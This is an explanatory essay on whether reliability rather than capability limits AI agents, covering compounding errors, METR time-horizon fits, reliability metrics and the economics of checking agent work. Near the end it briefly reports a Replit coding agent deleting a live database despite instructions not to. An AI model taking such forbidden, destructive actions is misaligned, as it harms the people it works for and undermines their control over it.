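# Is reliability, rather than intelligence, what limits AI agents and their economic impact?

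## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Since 2023, several AI researchers have argued that AI agents are held back less by a lack of intelligence than by too many small failures at things they can already do. On this view, each further cut in the failure rate lets an agent finish longer tasks and makes its work more valuable.

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many actions, such as running code or using a browser, while an ordinary chatbot gives one answer. Engineers measure an agent's reliability in "nines". A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine cuts failures tenfold. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in VentureBeat, calls a demo that works 90% of the time "just the first nine".

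An agent's per-step success rate is its chance of getting one step of a task right, given that the earlier steps went well. Small differences in this rate matter for the success rate on the whole task because errors accumulate. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Computer Weekly that a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest".

The claim also depends on distinguishing capability from reliability. Capability is whether a system can do a task in at least some attempts, and reliability is how consistently it does so across repeated attempts and small changes in conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, called the two "somewhat orthogonal". Their example is an AI travel agent that books the right destination nine times in ten. The agent can book holidays, but hardly anyone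 would use it, because people expect a consumer product to work every time, like ordinary software. They added that the techniques that get a system to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

The same two researchers later helped write a fuller definition in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. The paper splits reliability into consistency (repeat runs give the same result), robustness (performance doesn't collapse when someone rewords the instructions or a tool breaks), predictability (the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (failures do limited damage). These measures are very different from counting the nines in a success rate (90%, 99%, 99.9%). For example, if an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task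 is (2p − 1)². That gives 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time, 0.64 for one that succeeds 90% of the time, and 1 for one that either always succeeds or always fails. The people below nearly always use "reliability" to mean the share of attempts that succeed.

### From "reliability" to "nines of reliability"

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the argument twice in March 2023, more strongly in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that language models already had many of the capabilities people wanted, and that reliability was "currently the single biggest obstacle" to their being truly useful. His example was a model that summarizes a long document. The summary is somewhat useful as it stands, but much more useful to a reader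 who knows that it leaves out nothing important. He expected the next two years of progress to centre on this kind of trust. Nvidia, in *AI Opener* (2023), quoted him as saying "The frontier is in reliability".

Sutskever hedged the other statement more. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, asked him what share of GDP would come from AI by 2030. Sutskever would not commit himself, since he could imagine either a huge share or a disappointingly small one. Patel then asked what would best explain it if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever said twice that he really did not think this was likely, but if he had to pick one cause, "it would be reliability". People would still have to look over the answers and double-check everything, which "puts a damper on the economic value". Since he did not expect this outcome, it would be wrong to count him among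 those who predicted that AI would disappoint.

The loss in that answer comes from the time a person spends checking, and has nothing to do with agents or long chains of steps. If one answer in twenty is wrong and a careful user can't tell which, they have to check all twenty.

Earlier in the same interview, Sutskever was asked how long businesses had before the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can). He compared language models with Tesla's self-driving software. A Tesla, he said, looks as if it does everything but clearly has a long way to go in reliability, and language models might be in a similar place. Patel later tried to sum up his position as being that the models will be technologically mature and the only question is whether they will be reliable enough. Sutskever did not accept the summary. "In some sense," he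 answered, "not reliable means not technologically mature." Here he treated reliability as part of what it means for the technology to work. That is a little at odds with what he told Huang, that the issue was less whether a network shows some capability than how reliably it does so, which implies that a capable system might still be unreliable.

The phrase "nines of reliability" entered the argument a year later, in *How LLMs actually think* (2024), where the subject was now agents. Patel talked with Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, and Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic. Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not keep working on a task for hours or weeks, and he wondered whether longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would help.

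Douglas disagreed with the diagnosis. He thought the slow start had more to do with "nines of reliability". A model that cannot chain tasks together with a high enough chance of success will never look like an agent, however much text it can hold. He therefore guessed that agents might arrive suddenly after a period of little visible progress. He thought GPT-4-class models were not good enough, but the next increase in scale might bring the extra nine of reliability, even if the model's average prediction error had barely changed.

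Bricken supported him with a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on "emergent" abilities, meaning skills that seem to appear all at once in larger models. If a test counts an answer as right only when the model gets each of the last five tokens (word fragments) right, the chance of a right answer is the product of the chances for each token. That product stays near zero while the individual chances improve, and then rises sharply. Douglas noted that a smoother measure can show the gradual improvement. Patel gave the example of coding problems, where a model may go from solving a problem once in a thousand tries to once in a hundred and then once in ten, while an ordinary pass-or-fail score would show very little until late.

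Patel then made what is still the best objection to this framing. If agents fail because errors multiply when one task follows another, he asked, isn't that the difficulty with long tasks? Over ten or a hundred tasks in a row, a slightly lower success rate on each makes completing them all much less likely. Douglas agreed: "That is exactly the problem." He said the trouble was that the base success rate on a single task was 90%, and that at 99% chaining would stop being a problem. That is reasonable for ten tasks in a row, which an agent with a 99% success rate on each would complete about 90% of the time. It is too optimistic for a hundred, which the same agent would complete only a little more than a third of the time.

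Their remaining disagreement affects what developers should do. If working for a long time is a separate skill, developers have to teach it, but if a long task is only many short ones in a row, they can raise the success rate on short tasks and models will manage longer ones too. Douglas admitted that nobody had studied the question properly. Most academic tests posed single problems, and he estimated that even the tasks in SWE-bench, in which models fix real faults in software projects, took under an hour. He wanted tests that group tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days and measure how often a model completes each kind. He argued that these success rates would show how far a family of jobs could be automated, which scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, could not.

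### Second thoughts in 2025

The two guests, both now at Anthropic, returned fourteen months later for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (May 2025). Patel reminded Douglas of the extra nines and asked whether they were still what stopped software agents from doing a full day's work. Douglas said his earlier description was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them". He now pointed to missing context, complicated changes across many files, and the scope of the task. He said agents could handle very hard problems that were clearly defined, but struggled when the task was vague and they had to find things out as they went. This was a change of mind, since he had said in 2024 that context was not the limiting factor, although "context" in that interview mainly meant how much text fits into the model.

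The change came from a success in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Douglas said that this had finally worked for language models, and that it gave "expert human reliability and performance" wherever there was a good feedback loop, meaning a clean signal of right or wrong such as a passed software test. The proof so far came from competitive programming and mathematics. He still cared about reliability, but he now thought that developers knew how to achieve it for work a computer can check, and that the remaining difficulty was with work that gives no such signal. He forecast that within about a year agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work.

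Bricken still thought that agents were limited by a lack of nines of reliability, as he said they had been in 2024, because people who set a model up carefully got far more out of it than the average user believed possible. Patel raised a paper from Tsinghua University, which found that a model without reinforcement learning can answer the same questions as one with it if given enough tries, but has a lower chance of success on each try. Douglas doubted that the result would hold for models with much more reinforcement learning. Bricken thought it was consistent with his view, because real work involves so many possible actions that much of the value lies in getting the model to settle on the sensible ones. He also cited an early internal demo in which a model that operates a computer planned him a camping trip on a US government booking site. He said the model needed more nines of reliability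 to become a dependable product, because the internet is full of cookie banners and other random obstacles.

Douglas himself also returned to the worry about reliability. When Patel asked if an agent would be able to do his taxes by May 2026, Douglas thought it would manage to click through the software, but not "with a high degree of trust". He thought it might well miss something.

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was running his own company, SSI, returned to the subject that November. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Patel remarked that models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply, a mild form of the case he had asked Sutskever to imagine in 2023. Sutskever called it very confusing that models did well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug.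 The model apologizes and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points that one out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first.

This time Sutskever went beyond reliability and offered two possible explanations for why models score well on tests but work clumsily. The first, which he called the more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, so that they miss basic things. The second is that trainers take ideas for practice tasks from the tests, because they want good scores when the model is released. This would explain the gap if models also generalize poorly, as Sutskever believes they do. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and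 he said today's models are like the first, only more so.

He was also struck by how robust people are, even at skills such as mathematics and coding, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. He took that as a sign that humans simply learn better. On this account, unreliability is a real problem, but it is a symptom of models learning less well than people do. More practice on the tested tasks could make a model more reliable at those tasks while leaving it as erratic as before on everything else.

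### Four separate claims

"Reliability is the bottleneck" now covers at least four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

Patel, Douglas and Hassabis agree that errors compound over long tasks. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it describes real agents less well if they notice and fix their mistakes.

A stronger claim is that agents lack reliability and not capability. Compounding errors would hurt an unintelligent system as much as an intelligent one, so they can't settle whether this is true. Repeated attempts are better evidence. An agent that completes a task in three out of ten tries has an ability that could be made more reliable, while one that fails all of a thousand tries has shown no such ability. Bricken and Douglas disagreed about this claim in 2025, and Sutskever's remark about technological maturity gives reason to doubt that anyone can cleanly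 separate reliability from capability.

Sutskever argued in 2023 that the need to check AI's work limits its economic value. This can apply even to short tasks, because it depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper* (2026), accept lower reliability from tools such as coding assistants, because somebody reviews the output. For agents that act alone where mistakes are serious, they would want between 99.9% and 99.999% of tasks done correctly before they stopped worrying about how the rest fail. They suspect that the gap between capability and reliability is one reason AI has not yet had rapid effects on employment.

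The claim that agents will suddenly become useful when they gain the next nine of reliability is the most speculative of the four, and Douglas offered it only as something that might happen. It requires a threshold below which an agent is worth little and above which it is worth a lot. Single jobs may well have such a threshold, but it is different for booking travel than for drafting code. If thresholds vary from job to job, agents' value to the economy as a whole could climb fairly steadily. Bricken's description of agents in May 2025 lends some support to this. He said they could already save him a whole day on routine website code but were nowhere near that on other tasks.

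## How do small errors add up over a long task, and do real agents fail that way?

Suppose an agent must get all n steps of a task right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. The longest task it can finish at a chosen success rate s is therefore ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Per-step success rate | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length with even odds |
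|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | about 693 steps |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the task an agent can complete at the same odds about ten times longer. Requiring a higher chance of success makes the achievable task much shorter. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has even odds of completing a 693-step task, but a 99% chance of completing only about 10 steps. To have even odds of completing Hassabis's 5,000-step plan, an agent could fail only about once in 7,200 steps.

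The formula can also illustrate the sudden jumps that Bricken described. If developers halve an agent's per-step failure rate every year, starting from 10%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from 0.003% to 0.6%, 8%, 28%, 53% and then 73%. Meanwhile, the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing only doubles each year, from 7 steps to 14, 27, 55, 111 and then 222. This arithmetic is behind Douglas's guess that agents might arrive suddenly.

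The paper that Bricken cited in support, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, makes the same point about test scores. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they found that over 92% of the abilities that seemed to appear abruptly did so under two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models by how far each was from the right one, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. The jump can still matter a great deal in practice, because a customer who pays only for finished bookings also gives no credit for a near miss, and gets nothing from an agent that completes 95 steps out of 100.

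### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent cannot correct its mistakes. Any of these assumptions can be badly wrong.

If 99 steps of a 100-step task are trivial and one is beyond the agent, its average per-step success rate is 99%. The formula then predicts a 37% chance of finishing the task, but the real chance is zero. When errors are linked, the formula can instead underestimate the chance of success. If an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of a hundred and gets every step of that run wrong, but is otherwise perfect, it also averages 99% per step. Yet it finishes the task 99% of the time, because whenever it gets the first step right, it has understood the instructions and will get the rest right too.

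Recovery has the most practical importance. An agent that catches and fully repairs 90% of its mistakes gains exactly one nine of reliability, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. If it used to get 90% of steps right, it now in effect gets 99% right, and the task length at which it has even odds of success rises from 7 steps to 69.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in 2023 to argue that current language models were "doomed". A model writes one token at a time. If each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

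The reply to LeCun's argument is that a model can notice a wrong token and correct it later. The risk of error also varies, since most tokens are nearly automatic and only a few involve real decisions. If every token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that couldn't be corrected, a model would get a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 tries. Yet reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, often produce that much text on a hard mathematics problem and get it right, and they do better with the working than without it. The formula could fit these results if e, the error rate per token, were extremely small, but then it would no longer show that models are bound to fail at lengths people care about. LeCun's argument does hold for a system that can't recover from errors, so whether it applies to agents depends on how well they recover in practice.

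### Testing the formula on real agents

Most people study this using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. They introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's o3 it was about 110 minutes. METR (2026) later expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, including an increase from 14 to 31 in tasks lasting eight hours or more.

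As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors do most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task about six times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve through the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Human time measures the size of the task rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter.

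Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He treated each minute of human working time as a step and assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute. This is pⁿ again, with n counted in minutes. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work by doing one day after the other. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

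If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough, given how noisy the measurements were. He also found that his one-parameter curve fitted six agents roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. He took this fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

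The human results did not fit this pattern. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% at twelve hours, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better than agents at repairing their errors. Ord pointed out a simpler explanation, that the human curve pools people of different ability. By twelve hours most of the remaining successes come from the strongest people, so the curve flattens even if each person's hazard is constant.

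Gus Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. Engineers use this curve for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds a parameter, k, to Ord's curve. The hazard, or risk of failure at each moment, is constant if k is 1, rises over time if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had much lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton tentatively interpreted this to mean that scaling up makes models err less often, but doesn't make them as unlikely as humans to fail once they are well into a task.

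Ord changed his mind within weeks. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The new curve had an extra adjustable number, and he was convinced because that number was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every model. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, because adding such a number never makes the fit worse.

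The fits don't show that agents become less likely to go wrong as they work, because they use only whether an agent passed each task, not when it went wrong. Ord's first essay had already noted that the argument about pooled people also applies to pooled tasks. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average hazard will appear to fall with task length even if the hazard on each task is constant.

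There is good evidence that tasks do differ this much. METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded in all six attempts on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all six attempts on only about one task in 64. A 50% horizon therefore depends much more on which tasks an agent can do than on chance.

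### Longer or just harder?

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* uses this idea to build an alternative, in which a longer task is more likely to contain one especially hard subtask, and the agent fails if it can't do that subtask. In his toy version, the task draws a number of random difficulties in proportion to its length, the agent draws a number of random scores in proportion to its skill, and the agent succeeds if its highest score exceeds the highest difficulty. The success rate then exactly follows METR's curve with β equal to 1. In METR's fits, Hilton found β between about 0.7 and 1.1 for the AI models and 0.56 for humans. He thought noise in the measured task lengths could explain why most were a little under 1.

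Neither model can be complete, as Hilton said. Ord's leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out the chance of failing an easy subtask. Ord liked the idea of varying difficulty, but thought it more natural to have the agent face every subtask in turn, each with its own chance of success. He already regarded his constant hazard rate as a first approximation that a better model would eventually outperform.

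A later analysis gives Hilton some support. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data, rather than assuming, how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. If a 30-minute task were like fifteen 2-minute tasks in a row, an agent that passed 95% of the 2-minute tasks would pass only 46% of the 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose close to linearly with the logarithm of human time.

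The choice of curve matters little around the 50% horizon but a great deal at high success rates. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Here is what each curve implies for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (Ord, 2025) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
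| Hardest subtask, β = 1 (Hilton) | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.9 (Hamilton) | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 (Hamilton) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

The data can't show which row is right. Hamilton's Weibull curve fit the data better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. He estimates that telling the two apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord now calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish them, partly because a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

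There is another reason to distrust the 1.4-minute figure. With the human value of k, 0.37, and a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, the same formula gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. People are obviously more reliable than that, so a curve that fits well at middling success rates can be badly wrong at very high ones.

METR's published 80% horizons have fallen further behind its 50% horizons. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported from METR's evaluation that GPT-5 had horizons of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, a ratio of 0.18. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR (2026) put the 80% horizon at a little over one hour and the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, a ratio of roughly a tenth. On the face of it, the newest of these models is the furthest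 from Ord's 0.32, and the gap between what agents can sometimes do and what they can do dependably has widened.

Some of this is probably an artefact of the curve. It assumes near-perfect results on very short tasks, so a few silly failures there flatten the whole line, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR removed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours, which brings the ratio back above a fifth. Of the curves METR compared, the one that best predicted results on unseen tasks gave every model the same steepness and therefore the same ratio, so the widening may be mostly noise.

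The horizon estimates are also rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The human task times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

### Making a task longer without making it harder

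METR's longer tasks are usually also harder, so they can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Two experiments from 2025 isolated the effect of length by stringing together many easy steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models were perfect or nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model and the best in the main comparison, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than small ones, even when both were almost flawless on a single turn.

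The per-step success rate also fell as the task went on, so the hazard rose, whereas in Hamilton's fits it fell. To find out why, the researchers gave the models made-up histories with varying numbers of mistakes in the earlier answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy dropped somewhat even when the history was free of errors, so length alone did some harm. It dropped further the more mistakes the history contained, which means that a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. Bigger models also showed this effect.

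For ordinary models, the formula was too optimistic because one error led to others. Training models to reason before they answer removed much of this effect. These reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could do over 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reduced errors without changing the model itself. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, chose a single move without seeing the full history of moves. They asked the model repeatedly for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of the others, and discarded answers that were too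 long or badly formatted because these tended to be signs of confusion. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula shows why so few votes were enough. Without voting, a model that gets one move in 500 wrong would make about 2,100 mistakes over the puzzle. If its errors are independent, a wrong move gets three votes ahead only about once in 124 million times. Voting then raises accuracy per move from 99.8% to about 99.999999%, and the chance of a perfect run is about 99%.

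But Meyerson and colleagues told the model how to solve the puzzle, and the puzzle divides into moves that are about equally easy. METR would not count such a job as one long task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Nobody can list the steps in such a job in advance and put each one to a vote. Voting also removes only occasional errors. If a model gets a step wrong more often than right, and keeps making the same mistake, the wrong answer will usually win.

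## Is it unreliability or limited ability that keeps agents from being more useful?

Two agents that each succeed in 60% of their attempts can need different improvements. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving any task. If each agent tries every task eight times, we should expect these results.

| | Always solves the same 60% | Has a 60% chance on every task |
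|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 60% | 1.7% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 60% | 99.9% |

Only the agent with a 60% chance on every task lacks reliability. It can already do nearly all the tasks, and a developer who made it consistent could bring its success rate close to 100%. The other agent is perfectly consistent and needs new abilities before it can solve more tasks. In the meantime, its users can learn which tasks it fails and give those to a person. Most benchmarks report only an average success rate, which doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

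Both unreliability and limited ability hold real agents back. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solves about a third, never solves about a third, and sometimes solves the rest. If it solves the "sometimes" tasks half the time, its overall success rate is about 50%. Solving those tasks every time would raise that to about 67%, while solving the tasks it now always fails would raise it to about 83%. On these figures, limited ability causes about two-thirds of the failures and unreliability about one-third. At least for this agent on these tasks, that counts against the strong claim that agents lack reliability and not capability.

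Six attempts per task is not many, though, since an agent that solves a task 10% of the time will fail all six more often than not. Compounding can also make unreliability look like inability. An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes a 100-step task about once in 170 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all six, even though it can do every step. Checking where each attempt fails would help distinguish the two, because repeated failures at the same step suggest that the agent can't do it, while scattered failures suggest slips. Still, random slips at a steady rate can't explain the third of tasks that GPT-5 always solved.

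### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group that proposed the four-part definition of reliability, have tried to measure it separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

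They ran each task five times and computed twelve metrics:

- Four metrics for consistency compare the outcome, the types of action, the order of actions and the cost from run to run.
- Three for robustness compare success rates before and after the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail a fifth of the time.
- Three for predictability use the agent's own rating of its confidence after each task. Calibration is whether that confidence matches the success rate on average, discrimination is whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a third score combines the two.
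- Two for safety record how often the agent broke a rule, such as by refunding the wrong amount, and how serious the breach was.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

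Of the parts of the score, calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of going about a task. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request. On GAIA, newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but no better at telling which tasks they had failed. That weakness matters because an agent that could flag its likely failures would let people check only those.

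A model's consistency score can fall when the model improves. Suppose an older model fails a task in all five runs and a newer one solves it in three. The newer model is more useful, but its outcome consistency on that task is 0.04, while the older model scores a perfect 1. Models that keep learning to solve tasks at the edge of their ability will therefore look less reliable than a user would judge them to be. This is a side effect of the researchers designing the metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise the scores.

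They also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks and that people keep designing harder ones. Below 100%, two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as in the 60% example.

The study is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large it is. Fortune (2026) reported on an earlier version, in which reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and a seventh as fast on customer service. In the current version, reliability improved more on customer service than on the general benchmark. Readers had also found a mistake in the earlier consistency calculation. The study is also limited to 191 tasks in total and one software set-up per benchmark.

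Reliability could still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In their summary of the earlier version, Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that agents would reach 100% reliability in three years if progress continued in a straight line. They don't believe it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

### When is an unreliable agent worth using?

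Sutskever's worry about having to double-check everything can be turned into a simple calculation. Let H be the time a person needs for a task, a the cost of running the agent and c the cost of checking its work, all in hours of human labour. The agent succeeds with probability p. Assume that the check catches every failure, and that a person then does the task from scratch. Delegating costs a + c + (1 − p)H on average, and doing the task without the agent costs H, so delegating pays if

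a + c < pH

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can be well worth using, but only if its failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and an agent runs for 0.1 hours and succeeds 46% of the time. When it fails, the person does the task themselves. If checking the agent's work takes half an hour, delegating takes 2.76 hours on average and saves more than an hour. If checking takes two hours, delegating takes 4.26 hours on average, longer than doing the task without the agent.

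When a person checks all of an agent's work, making an already reliable agent more reliable saves little time. With a half-hour check, the average time the person spends per task falls from 2.76 hours at 46% success to 1 hour at 90%, 38 minutes at 99% and 36 minutes at 99.9%. Checking takes up 30 of those last 36 minutes. Saving much more time would mean skipping the check, and whether that is wise depends on how much damage an undetected error does. If such an error wastes 100 hours, skipping the check saves time on average only when the agent succeeds more than about 99.5% of the time.

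| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate above which skipping the check pays |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 92% |
| 100 hours | 99.5% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.95% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.995% |

Each tenfold increase in the damage from a failure requires about one more nine of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%. Added reliability therefore matters most when an agent acts without review and its mistakes do serious damage. It also matters when a review would come too late. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Inspecting the finished work could not have prevented the deletion.

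Real checks also miss some failures. Suppose the half-hour check catches 95% of failures and each one it misses leads to 100 hours of extra work. Delegating the four-hour task then saves time only if the agent succeeds more than about 61% of the time, whereas 15% would be enough with a perfect check. Unreliable agents are therefore riskier when their errors are hard to see, even if a person reads everything they produce.

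Machine-checked mathematical proofs are at the opposite extreme. A computer can verify each step of a formal proof at almost no cost, so a mathematician can rerun the agent until a proof passes. The average cost is then a/p, and with the numbers above, delegating is worthwhile if the agent succeeds in more than one in 40 attempts. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails, however, and someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

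Checking results is still a burden in mathematics as a whole. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a collection of an internal model's results, which OpenAI released on 6 October with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others that day.

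### What happens when researchers delegate real work?

Some of the most direct evidence on agents doing real work comes from OpenAI researchers' own use of coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

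In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded with no intervention at all. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The human times in these figures are estimates. In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and called its measurements preliminary. It then changed its method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise might partly reflect better-chosen tasks.

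Even so, the figures suggest that agents don't need several nines of reliability to be useful. Researchers were already making heavy use of agents that failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, at least without help. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. The Rundown AI also reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Conditions at OpenAI are unusually favourable, since the users are experts who can judge the work quickly and the company pays for the computing. For most other employers, $2,400 a day would not be a negligible cost.

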